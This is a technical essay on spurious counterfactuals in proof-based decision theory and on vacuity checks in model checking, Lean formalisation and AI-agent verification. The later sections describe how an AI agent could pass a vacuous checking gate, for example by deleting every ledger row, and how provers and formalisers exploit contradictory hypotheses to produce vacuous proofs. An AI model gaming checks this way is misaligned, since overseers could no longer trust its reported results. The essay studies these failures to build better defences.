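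The (0, 0) agent does worse. Suppose PA proves that the agent rejects the $10. The agent then stores 0 for the $10 bill and either 0 or 5 for the $5 bill. Because ties go to the $5, it takes the $5 in both cases. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent rejects the $10, and the agent takes the $5. Its correct choice under the original rule depended on how it would break a tie that never arises.

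Removing only the malignant proofs is also difficult, because whether a proof is malignant depends on the true payoffs as well as on the proof. The derivation for the (0, 0) agent never uses the $5 bill's payoff, so the agent would store the same 0 and take the same $10 even if the other bill were worth more than 10. An auditor reading the proofs could therefore sort the malignant from the harmless only by knowing the true payoffs, and would then already know which action was best. Slepnev's agent avoids this difficulty because its way of comparing actions makes every spurious proof harmless, at least in problems where PA proves an outcome for every action.

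The Alignment Forum's entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines the term as an evaluation of an action that is spuriously low and provable only because it is self-fulfilling. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent chose well. In the entry's example, an agent goes left because it has concluded that going right would yield −10, and the entry leaves open which way was better. The (0, 0) agent's value for the $5 bill fits the definition, but Fallenstein's harmless conditional does not, because it overstates the value of the $5.

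A spurious proof can also exist without the agent using it. This can happen with an agent that checks outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy that provably leads to the outcome being checked. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein argue, citing Benson-Tilsen, that there is no policy that PA can prove such an agent rejects, because the agent would then adopt it. *Third-person counterfactuals* describes an exception. If action 1 provably leads to the best outcome and the agent checks it first, the agent stops there, and PA can prove that it rejects action 2. Vacuous proofs about action 2 then exist, but the agent never searches for them, so no false comparison enters its decision. This agent is in a better position than the (0, 0) agent, although both choose correctly.

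Soares and Fallenstein nevertheless deny that the agent's success shows that its counterfactuals are right. They want a theoretical understanding of why an algorithm decides well, because the algorithm may have to act in situations its programmers did not foresee. To show what is missing, they apply the same search to another program, which always returns Low. In its universe, the outcome is 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program does not return Medium, so it also proves "if the program returns Medium, the outcome is 3". A search that tries Medium before High will therefore name Medium as the program's best policy, although High has the better outcome.

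The search cannot make this mistake about an agent that acts on its results. Such an agent would return Medium, contradicting the proof that it never does. Soares and Fallenstein call this protection "self-referential trickery". The protection is absent when one program evaluates another, because the program that always returns Low will do so whatever the search concludes. An auditor who uses these conditionals to work out what an agent could have earned also lacks this protection, because the auditor's conclusion cannot change a choice the agent has already made.

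## Attempts to define a legitimate counterfactual

An agent that is still deciding uses first-person counterfactuals, such as "if I take the $5, I will get 5". An auditor who examines the choice afterwards uses third-person counterfactuals, such as "if the agent had taken the $5, it would have got 5". The auditor needs a standard for judging which counterfactuals are legitimate only for actions the agent rejected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, most theorists accept modus ponens for simple counterfactuals: if A is true, and C would be true if A were true, then C is true. The agent took the $10 and received 10, so any acceptable counterfactual about taking the $10 must agree with that outcome.

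The material conditional meets this requirement, but it doesn't constrain rejected actions. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* traces the five-and-ten problem to using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", a substitution that lets people reuse existing proof systems.

An auditor could keep the proof system but accept "A() = a → U() = u" only if PA proves it and does not prove A() ≠ a. For the program that always returns Low, the auditor would then get no answer about Medium, which is better than a wrong one. But the auditor would also get no answer about any action that an agent without an oracle rejects, because PA can verify the agent's completed run. The auditor can get answers about rejected actions only when the agent uses an oracle, and even then an answer can be wrong, as an example below shows.

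Another option is to ask what a different program would have got in the agent's place. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* objects to assuming that f(x) = b when f(x) equals a. It recommends "raw counterfactuals", which stay consistent by also changing whatever else would have had to be different. Its example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box that holds $1,000. Imagining that the agent chooses differently requires changing its past self, and therefore the prediction. The imagined scenario is consistent, but it contains a different program, and many different programs take the $5 in the five-and-ten universe. They all get $5 because the problem is fair. In an unfair problem, the auditor would have to decide which program to imagine.

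Some recent accounts of counterfactuals suit an agent making a decision better than an auditor reviewing it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that are part of the universe they predict. When such an agent considers an action to which its own policy gives zero probability, it infers that it is in a different universe from the real one. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that reason this way can both cooperate without either having a reason to change. But an auditor wants to know what the rejected action would have led to in the agent's actual universe. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggests that "you should have done B instead of A" is often a claim about similar choices in the future. An auditor could test that claim by giving the agent more problems, but the results would not show which derivation the agent acted on in the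 decision being audited.

### Much shorter proofs

In 2011, a commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested that a conditional P → Q is silly if either "not P" or Q has a shorter proof than the conditional. The easiest way to prove such a conditional would be to prove that P is false, or that Q is true regardless of P. Slepnev replied that one could defeat this criterion by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

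Scott Garrabrant later conjectured at a workshop on decision theory that ψ is a legitimate consequence of φ if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ. The idea is attractive because a vacuous proof works equally well for either conclusion. Once PA has proved A() ≠ 5, it can prove both "A() = 5 → U() = 0" and "A() = 5 → U() ≠ 0" in one more step. A large difference in length therefore suggests that the shorter proof used something else, such as the code of U. Garrabrant left "much shorter" and "length" undefined, and offered the conjecture only as a sufficient condition for legitimacy. Most people at the workshop expected it to fail, but struggled to find a counterexample and began to call it the "Trolljecture".

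Sam Eisenstat found one, and presented a simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
U():  if A() = 1:
          if PA is consistent, return 10
          otherwise, return 0
      otherwise, return 5

A():  if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
      otherwise, return 2
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 would yield 10. The agent nevertheless takes action 2 and gets 5, because PA does not prove that action 1 yields 10. PA instead proves that action 1 yields 0, as follows.

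1. Suppose, within PA, that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0.
2. By the code of U, PA is consistent, because otherwise U would have returned 0.
3. By the code of A, the agent's search succeeded, so □(A() = 1 → U() = 10).
4. PA can check that the search succeeded, so □(A() = 1). With line 3, this gives □(U() = 10).
5. If PA also proved "A() = 1 → U() = 0", it would prove U() = 0 and contradict itself. By line 2 it is consistent, so it does not prove this conditional. In other words, PA does not refute the supposition in line 1.
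6. So if we add line 1 to PA as an axiom, the resulting theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that theory is inconsistent.
7. PA therefore refutes line 1, which means that it proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.

Since U returns 0 only if PA is inconsistent, PA also proves "if A() = 1, then PA is inconsistent".

PA cannot prove the opposite conditional, "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA cannot rule this case out without proving its own consistency. The conjecture's condition therefore holds as strongly as possible, since one conditional has a proof and the other has none. If the conjecture were right, returning 1 instead of 2 would have given the agent 0 and made arithmetic inconsistent.

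The cautious auditor also fails on this example. PA does not prove A() ≠ 1, for the same reason that it does not prove the opposite conditional, so the auditor would accept that action 1 yields 0. The 2011 criterion fails too, because PA proves neither A() ≠ 1 nor U() = 0. The Troll Bridge problem, on which some agents designed to avoid spurious proofs fail, relies on similar reasoning.

Proof lengths can be compared only if both proofs exist. Eisenstat ensures this by limiting the agent's search to proofs up to length n. The wrong conditional then has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. The right conditional is also provable in PA, by tracing the agent's full run and showing that it does not take action 1. But this proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

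Another possible defence is that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in PA could perhaps regard PA's consistency as something its action controls. But ignorance would be a reason to leave the value of action 1 open. Eisenstat similarly argues that even someone unsure whether action 1 would yield 0 or 10 should be surprised by a definition that gives 0 with certainty.

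### Reasoning from inconsistent axioms

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by starting from axioms that are inconsistent on purpose. Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from a set of axioms S. The value of φ is then

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

For example, if φ has a proof of length 10 and the shortest proof of ¬φ has length 990, the value of φ is 0.99. An inconsistent S proves both, but the statement with the shorter proof gets the higher value.

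For Eisenstat's universe, let S consist of PA, the statement that PA is consistent, and A() = 1. S is inconsistent, because PA's consistency implies that the agent takes action 2. But U() = 10 follows from S in a few steps using the definition of U, while a proof of U() = 0 has to use the incompleteness theorem. So U() = 10 correctly gets a value near 1. The revised conjecture was that such values identify the correct third-person counterfactuals if S also includes the consistency of PA plus its consistency statement, the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on for enough steps.

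Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a version of this conjecture that assumes PA is sound. The counterexample uses a statement X that is unrelated to the decision and has no short proof or disproof. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b yields 5. The agent takes a if it finds a short proof that a yields 10, and otherwise takes b. It finds no such proof, so it takes b.

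Now assume that the agent took a. Given its code, there is a short proof that a yields 10. PA is sound, so a does yield 10. This argument takes a few lines and works even if X is false, in which case a would really have yielded 0. There should be no comparably short proof that a yields 0, because it would give a short disproof of X. If X is a claim that every number passes some mechanical check, the argument needs only PA's consistency, because a consistent PA cannot prove a false claim of that kind. According to an update to the post, the revised conjecture fails.

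If the shortest contradiction from S has length N, every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). This bound fits the intuition that a mathematician can say much more about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false than if 1 + 1 were 3. But it does not fit the history of naive set theory. Mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from its axioms before they noticed Russell's paradox, a short contradiction.

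*Counterfactual Induction* tries to build proof-length counterfactuals into logical induction, a method that prices mathematical statements in a kind of betting market. It finds that the prices cannot always be probabilities. For example, if exactly one of four events must happen, there are four statements of the form "one of these three events happens." Their probabilities must add up to 3, but proof lengths could give each statement a value of about 1/2, for a total of about 2. A trader could then make a guaranteed profit of about 1 from any market that priced the statements as probabilities. The post therefore replaces probabilities with a looser kind of measure, though its author could not show that the five conditions on the underlying values can all hold at once.

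An auditor can measure proof lengths, but a large difference in length is at best weak evidence that a conditional is legitimate, because in both of Eisenstat's examples the wrong answer has the short proof.

### Proofs that do not use the agent's code

A commenter in the same 2011 discussion suggested that a conditional might count as serious whenever it can be proved from the code of the universe U alone, however long the proof is. In Slepnev's example, U was Newcomb's problem, written so that the predictor fills the box by calling the agent A, and a second call to A makes the choice. One can prove from the code of U alone that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. The commenter doubted that every serious conditional would have such a proof.

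The criterion is sufficient when U depends on the agent only through visible calls to A. A proof that never uses the code of A still works when another program replaces A. Suppose PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 5" without using that code, and we replace A with a program that always returns 5. Then A() = 5 is true, so U returns 5. The proof therefore establishes what the auditor would have found by replacing the agent and running the universe. A spurious proof fails the test because it relies on A() ≠ 5, which is false of the replacement.

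The criterion can give the wrong result when a problem includes a copy of the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, suppose that U calls A for one player and a separately written copy, B, for the other. The good reason to cooperate is that both programs return the same action, and proving this requires comparing the code of B with the code of A. The criterion would reject this proof, even though it leads the agent to choose well.

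The criterion may also accept a bad counterfactual. If the auditor does not recognise B as a copy of A, B's code counts as part of the universe. Suppose B cooperates and this can be proved in PA by running B's code. Then "if A defects, the payoff is 3" has a proof that never mentions A's code, and the auditor would conclude that A gave up 3 to get 2. This calculation treats B's move as independent of A's. The criterion is therefore safe only after someone has found every copy and predictor of A. One participant in the 2011 discussion observed that anyone who can find every instance of A in the world, and so replace them all, has already solved the problem.

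The criterion becomes more lenient if the auditor may apply it to a rewritten universe U′, in which every call to A is explicit, whenever PA proves that U and U′ return the same result. But PA may prove this only because of what the agent actually does. If PA proves that the agent takes the $10, it also proves that the five-and-ten universe returns the same result as a program that pays 10 for the $10 bill and 0 for the $5 bill. The criterion would then accept the false 0 because it is part of the code of U′. To prevent this, the equivalence would have to hold whatever A returns. If U contains a disguised copy of A, proving that equivalence means proving that the copy always matches A, which again requires the agent's code.

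### No reasoning back from the action to its cause

Eisenstat traces the wrong conditional to line 3 of the derivation, which infers from the agent's taking action 1 that its proof search succeeded. The step is valid, because the agent takes action 1 only if the search succeeds. But the search causes the action, and someone who asks what would happen if the agent took action 1 does not mean to change what PA can prove.

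Causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects, have a standard way of blocking such steps. For example, low air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so a low reading is evidence of a coming storm unless someone pushed the needle down by hand. To work out the effect of pushing the needle, one deletes the arrow from pressure to the reading, sets the reading to "low", and follows only the arrows that lead out of it. Eisenstat wants a logical version of this operation, which would cut the connection between the proof search and the action, set the action to 1, and work forwards. PA would still be consistent, and U would return 10.

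Cutting the connection between the agent's code and its action would also stop the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. That proof combines the supposition A() = 10 with A() ≠ 10, which can't be derived from the agent's code without that connection.

Implications in PA have no causal direction, so there are no arrows to cut. PA treats "if the search fails, the agent does not take action 1" as equivalent to "if the agent takes action 1, the search succeeded". To define the cut, someone would have to specify which logical facts depend on which.

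Soares and Fallenstein describe a "logical graph" that has a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to every place where the algorithm runs. Changing the node therefore changes both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Building the graph from a description of the world is hard even for a fairly simple opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The opponent's move should depend on the agent's algorithm and on a random variable, but a search for exact copies of the algorithm would not find this dependence. The method also needs rules for how a change to one logical fact affects others. Another program's behaviour may correlate with the agent's even if the program never refers to the agent, for example because it relies on an imperfect model of the agent.

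*Operationalizing FDT* is a more recent attempt. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs. The post argues that a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason", and defines a logical intervention in three steps: forget any observed facts downstream of the action, cut the connections from upstream, and then set the action.

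Forgetting is unnecessary in ordinary causal graphs, where everything downstream of an action is still in the future, but it matters in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who can predict the hitchhiker's behaviour rescues them from the desert only if they will pay once they reach town. Rescue is worth 1000 and paying costs 1, so a hitchhiker who pays ends up with 999 and one who would not pay gets 0. A hitchhiker already in town has observed their own rescue, which is logically downstream of the decision to pay. Unless they set that observation aside, paying looks like a pure loss. An auditor is in a similar position, because they already know the action and the payoff when they examine the choice.

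The post suggests inferring the direction of the arrows from patterns of statistical independence, as researchers do with ordinary variables. Everything known for certain has probability 1, so these patterns are visible only to someone who does not yet know the facts. One would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance, perhaps by rewinding a logical inductor. An alternative is to treat two facts as related if their shortest proofs share structure. A commenter objected that this detects only positive relationships, because having a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove. The procedure still begins with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the user then checks and revises.

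It is unclear whether an auditor should forbid all backward reasoning. In the comments on *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, one commenter first thought that Eisenstat's second example showed nothing wrong, then noticed that it involves the same kind of backward reasoning as the first. The commenter considered replacing every instance of the agent's code in U with the chosen action, but this would miss a different program that bases its decision on the same mathematical fact. Inferring one program's action from the other's requires reasoning back to the fact they share. The commenter therefore still preferred the proof-length conjecture, since going back "a short way" seemed necessary for related algorithms. Nobody in the discussion specified how far back an agent may reason.

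An auditor with a full log could still flag every line that infers something about the agent's search from an assumed action. This would catch line 3 of Eisenstat's proof, but also some legitimate arguments about related programs, so someone would have to judge each case.

### Vacuism, impossible worlds and relevance

Philosophers disagree about whether a counterpossible can be false at all. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) introduces the dispute with two statements about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have recovered" seems false, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true. In the standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the possible worlds most like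 ours where its "if" part holds. No possible world contains a squared circle, so both statements are true by default on these theories. Timothy Williamson defends this position, called vacuism, arguing that it keeps the logic of conditionals strong.

Vacuism makes all counterfactuals about rejected actions true, as the material conditional does, so an auditor cannot use it to distinguish between them. A vacuist could still criticise an agent for valuing the $5 bill at 0, but would need a standard other than the truth of the counterfactual.

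Non-vacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false. Daniel Nolan added impossible worlds to the standard theory and required every possible world to be more like ours than any impossible one, so that ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual logic. "Taking the $5 would have yielded 0" can then be false, because the closest impossible world in which the agent takes the $5 may be one where it gets 5. The auditor wants this result, but impossible worlds need not obey any logic. Even in a world where the agent takes the $5 and the universe pays 5 for the $5, the agent could still not get 5.

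Huang and Wen address this by separating kinds of impossibility. They argue that gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but that someone who supposes it has atomic number 50 can still reason classically and conclude that it would still be a metal. They therefore place such suppositions in worlds that obey classical logic, separate from worlds where logic fails. A function selects the worlds that matter for each supposition. In the stronger of their two systems, it must always select at least one, so that no conditional is true merely because there are no worlds to check.

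"A() = 5" contradicts arithmetic together with the agent's code, but it is not a contradiction in form, like "P and not P", so it does not clearly belong in either a classical world or a world without logic. If the auditor puts it in a classical world, some part of the arithmetic or the code has to be false there, and the auditor must choose which. In a world without logic, nothing follows from it automatically. In both cases the selection function determines whether the agent gets 5 or 0, and the theory takes that function as given. Huang and Wen prove that their basic system is decidable, so a mechanical procedure can check whether a formula holds in every model, but an auditor's counterfactual about a particular program is not a formula that holds in every model.

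Relevant logic comes closer to a test that an auditor could apply to a proof. It accepts "if P then Q" only when P contributes to deriving Q, so it rejects the step from "not P" to "if P then Q", where Q can be anything. This blocks the move from A() ≠ 10 to "A() = 10 → U() = 0" in the five-and-ten argument. The resulting logic is weaker, however. Relevant logicians usually also give up the inference from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q, because it would let a contradiction imply everything. P gives "P or Q", and adding "not P" then gives Q. Ordinary arguments about programs routinely use this inference, for example to conclude that an agent that returns 5 or 10, and does not return 10, returns 5. An auditor would therefore have to recast many legitimate proofs before judging them.

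Requiring relevance also gives weaker protection than it seems to. Eisenstat's first proof uses both the assumption A() = 1 and the 0 in the code of U, so mechanical checks for vacuity would not flag the proof. Even in the five-and-ten universe, arithmetic can connect a false supposition to an arbitrary payoff. Suppose PA has proved A() = 10, and assume A() = 5. Then 5 = 10, and subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 5. By the code of U, U() = 5, so U() = 0. Every step uses what came before it, but the derivation still concludes that taking the $5 bill yields a payoff of 0.

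## Testing whether a proof is vacuous

Even without a general definition of a legitimate counterfactual, an auditor can still check whether a proof's conclusion played any part in the proof. A proof that derives its conclusion from "I do not take the $5" would work equally well for any payoff, and a computer can check for this. Hardware engineers have run such checks since the 1990s, and people who use AI to write formal mathematics now run them too.

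### Requirements that hold too easily

In model checking, a program verifies automatically that a system meets a specification. The specification is a formula about how the system behaves over time, and the model checker works out whether the formula holds in every run the system could have. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of a system that must acknowledge every request:

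AG(request → AF acknowledgment)

In the requirement AG(request → AF response), AG means "at every point of every run", and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens". A system that never receives a request meets this requirement, because the conditional is vacuously true at every point. If an engineer accidentally leaves requests out of the model, the model checker reports success without testing any response.

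Beatty and Bryant described this problem in 1994 and called it antecedent failure. Beer and colleagues later gave the definition that most early work used. A formula φ is vacuous in one of its parts, ψ, if replacing ψ with any other formula never changes whether the system satisfies φ. In a system without requests, the irrelevant part is "AF acknowledgment", because the formula would still hold if that part were replaced with "the fire alarm goes off".

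Nobody can try every replacement, but if ψ occurs only once, a single replacement is enough. The model checker substitutes whichever of "true" and "false" makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and runs again. For the acknowledgment, this is "false":

AG(request → false)

This formula means that no request ever occurs. If the system satisfies it, the original requirement would have held with anything in place of the acknowledgment, so the first pass was vacuous. Replacing "request" with "true" tests the "if" part in the same way. The system must then keep sending acknowledgments whether or not anyone requests them. If it does, the requests were irrelevant.

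Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The figure comes from one laboratory, but according to Gurfinkel and Chechik, later case studies supported the view that vacuity is a serious problem.

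Later researchers, including Kupferman and Vardi (2003), extended the method to more temporal logics and to formulas in which the same part occurs several times. They also worked on producing witnesses to non-vacuity. For the acknowledgment requirement, a witness would be a run in which a request occurs and the system answers it.

When part of a requirement appears more than once, the definition can make vacuity depend on irrelevant labels. For example, the requirement might be "if p is true now, p is true at the next step", checked on a system that alternates between two states, with p true in both. If p is the only label in the model, every formula has the same value in both states. The requirement therefore holds whatever formula replaces p, so it counts as vacuous. If a label q is added to one of the states, replacing p with q makes the requirement fail, so it no longer counts as vacuous,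 even though the system behaves as before. Armoni and colleagues objected to this dependence and proposed another definition, which Gurfinkel and Chechik extended to a wider class of temporal logics.

A specification can also be vacuous before there is any system to check it against. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) asked people who knew temporal logic to translate English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that a vehicle should, at some time in the first 30 seconds, exceed a speed of 100 and stay above it for 20 seconds. One respondent used the material conditional where the requirement needed "and", so the formula meant "at some time in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is above 100, it stays above 100 for 20 seconds". Every vehicle satisfies this, including a parked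 one. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the 30 seconds, the conditional is vacuously true at that moment. If the speed is above 100 throughout, the conditional is true at the start, because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds.

The same fault occurs in software that supervises AI agents. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies systems in which an agent works on a task until a separate program, called a gate, confirms that the work is done. The paper calls a gate vacuous if it passes when the agent's output is missing or empty. One of the paper's own gates checked that an agent had repaired a set of accounts by testing that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every row. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check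 whether any had been deleted.

Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. Its search pattern was built from a list of known case-law series, so it missed citations to any other series. A document whose only citation was an invented case in an unlisted series passed because the gate found no citations to reject.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in the gates of their published catalogue and attribute all of them to vacuity. By their own breakdown, a gate accepted bad work in 34 cases, rejected good work in 2, and in 11 rejected bad work but reported that it had been unable to run. To fix this, they make a gate check that the thing exists before checking anything else about it. The accounts gate, for example, now confirms that the original transactions are still there. The repaired gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged outputs, but they accepted 23.3% of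 outputs with new kinds of damage.

### Replacing the conclusion of a Lean proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A Lean theorem has hypotheses and a goal, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof derives the goal from the hypotheses. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) emphasises that the kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If the hypotheses contradict each other, the kernel correctly accepts a proof of any goal.

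In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) test for vacuity with a program that replaces the goal of a finished proof with an arbitrary symbol, VacQ, and compiles the proof again. Nothing is known about VacQ, so a proof that still compiles would establish any conclusion, most likely because its hypotheses are contradictory. Because VacQ has no meaning, the result does not depend on which other formulas are available, whereas it could under Beer and colleagues' definition.

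The case that prompted the test came from a project to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a US government reference work, into Lean. One entry describes the zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral, which takes complex numbers as inputs. It covers the zeros whose real and imaginary parts are both positive, lists them in order of absolute value, and gives an approximate formula for their positions far along the list. The Lean version instead assumed a list that contains every such zero and whose real parts keep increasing. No such list exists:

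1. Far along the library's list, the imaginary parts of the zeros get closer and closer to 0.
2. The function has a mirror symmetry, so swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero. There are therefore zeros whose real parts are as close to 0 as one likes.
3. The first zero on the Lean list should have the smallest real part of all, but by step 2 there is always a zero with a smaller one.

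One language model had translated the Lean statement back into English, and another had compared the result with the library entry and judged it faithful. The project found the contradiction only when it reviewed the proof. Mei and Douglas later ran several other methods on the same statement, most of them based on language models, and all of them accepted it, while the opaque-conclusion test flagged it.

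The opaque-conclusion test does not detect a statement whose goal is trivial. A proof of "x = x" works under any hypotheses, but it passes the test because it does not prove VacQ. Mei and Douglas therefore also check whether Lean's simplest proof methods can reach the goal immediately. That check raises false alarms, because many legitimate statements are true by definition. Across three outside datasets, their vacuity checks together flagged 39 statements. The datasets already labelled 13 of these as incorrect, and expert review found 5 more defects and 21 false alarms. These figures are little evidence of how well the opaque-conclusion test works, because it needs a finished proof and two of the datasets have none.

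A Lean proof is often a list of instructions, such as "simplify", and Lean searches for the detailed steps each time it compiles the proof. When an auditor replaces the theorem's conclusion with `False`, Lean may therefore find a contradiction in the hypotheses that the original proof did not use. A successful compilation shows that the hypotheses are contradictory, but not that the original proof relied on the contradiction. An auditor with a log of an agent's complete derivations avoids this problem because every step is already fixed.

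### A mistranslated olympiad problem

Ammanamanchi and colleagues work through an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. The original problem, shortlisted for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite periodic word W made of the letters a and b, whose smallest period N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive integer n. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that there are at least n nonempty ubiquitous words.

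To express that N is the *smallest* period, the Lean version added the condition that W does not repeat with period N′ for any N′ < N. But in Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so the condition also covers N′ = 0. Every word repeats with period 0, because shifting it by no places leaves it unchanged. A language model produced this proof:

1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2. N is greater than 2ⁿ, so N is greater than 0.
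2. By the added condition, W does not repeat with period 0.
3. But the letter at position z + 0 is the letter at position z, so W does repeat with period 0.
4. This is a contradiction, so there are at least n ubiquitous words.

Ubiquitous words appear only in the last line. The proof remains valid if we replace the conclusion with an arbitrary symbol, so the opaque-conclusion test would flag it. The fix is to require 0 < N′ < N, and CombiBench has since corrected the problem.

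A prover can flag such a flaw instead of exploiting it. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) tested *Ax-Prover* on problems that included faulty machine translations, and report that it noticed ill-posed theorems and pointed out the error.

### How often formal statements are vacuous

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for defects in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems with many duplicates. One of their programs looks for vacuous theorems by trying to prove that the hypotheses cannot all be true, as when a theorem assumes both x < 0 and x > 0. They found 398 defects that a computer could certify, but these include 199 cases of a benchmark assuming something as an axiom and 79 theorems with counterexamples, so the total is not a count of vacuous theorems.

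Vacuous theorems raise a prover's score by giving it easy successes, and false theorems lower it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written, and neither solved any. After corrections, one prover solved 3 and the other 2.

*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) measured how often AI systems write vacuous statements. Six systems translated 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook into Lean, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the results.

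| System | Exercises with at least one statement Lean accepts | Output files judged vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 21.5% | 2.3% |
| Codex, an agent based on GPT-5 | 95.5% | 4.6% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 36.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.4% | 20.2% |

Codex could read Lean's error messages and try again, which more than doubled the share of exercises with a statement that Lean accepted. But its share of vacuous output was about twice that of GPT-5 in a single attempt, so getting Lean to accept a statement evidently doesn't protect against vacuity.

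The judge's ratings were not calibrated against experts' ratings, so Lee and colleagues use them only to compare the systems. They also count statements whose conclusion is simply "true" as vacuous, which the opaque-conclusion test would miss. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Defending a large formal proof

When a formal proof has hundreds of thousands of lines, nobody can read all of it to look for a hidden contradiction. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, after using language models extensively in their research. The conjecture states that a certain class of curved spaces contains only the known examples, called Wolf spaces. They produced an ordinary proof and also had AI agents write about 240,000 lines of Lean, which assume up to 17 results from the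 literature as hypotheses.

Daura Serrano and colleagues call vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out, and describe two ways it could happen. Their Lean definitions might be so restrictive that no space satisfies them, so the theorem would apply to nothing. Or one of the results they assume might be false as they stated it, so the theorem's hypotheses could never all be met. Constructing a Wolf space in Lean would rule out the first possibility, much as finding a run with a request and an answer rules out vacuity in model checking. They have not done this yet, and they describe their evidence against both possibilities as indirect.

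Part of that evidence comes from an earlier stage, when the Lean version assumed 48 results. They had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to break it, either by proving the conjecture in a dimension they thought out of reach or by finding a counterexample to one of the assumptions. The agent did not reach the higher dimension, but it found that two of the assumptions were wrong. One was a mistake in the published literature, and the other was a mistranslation. After fixing both, they proved most of the remaining assumptions in Lean.

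They also point out that the formal proof follows the same strategy as the informal one, whereas they would expect the two to differ if they had formalised the concepts wrongly. They found small errors in their manuscript by comparing it with the formal version, which would be surprising if the formal theory were vacuous. They conclude that a serious flaw in the Lean version is about as unlikely as one in the informal proof.

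The attack is the strongest of these arguments because it could have failed, and partly did. The proof's resemblance to ordinary mathematics is good evidence that it does not exploit a contradiction, but weaker evidence that the theorem's statement is not vacuous. If one of the 17 assumptions were false, the theorem would be vacuous however natural its proof looked. The opaque-conclusion test would not detect this either, since a natural proof really uses its conclusion.

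### The stored claim that taking the $5 yields 0

Proof-based agents present the opposite situation, in which a false "if" part is normal and only some of the proofs are bad. Recall the agent that tries a payoff of 0 first for both bills, takes the $10, and stores the claim "A() = 5 → U() = 0". Suppose that a version of this agent searches for proofs without an oracle, and that its log contains this derivation:

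1. A() ≠ 5, by Löb's theorem and the agent's code.
2. Suppose A() = 5.
3. This contradicts line 1.
4. Therefore U() = 0.

The auditor can replace "U() = 0" in line 4 with an arbitrary symbol Q. The derivation is still valid, because anything follows from a contradiction. The auditor can conclude that the stored 0 is unrelated to the $5 bill.

Now suppose that the $5 bill is counterfeit, so the universe program really does return 0 to an agent that takes it. The same claim then has a different proof:

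1. Suppose A() = 5.
2. By the code of U, the program returns 0.
3. Therefore U() = 0.

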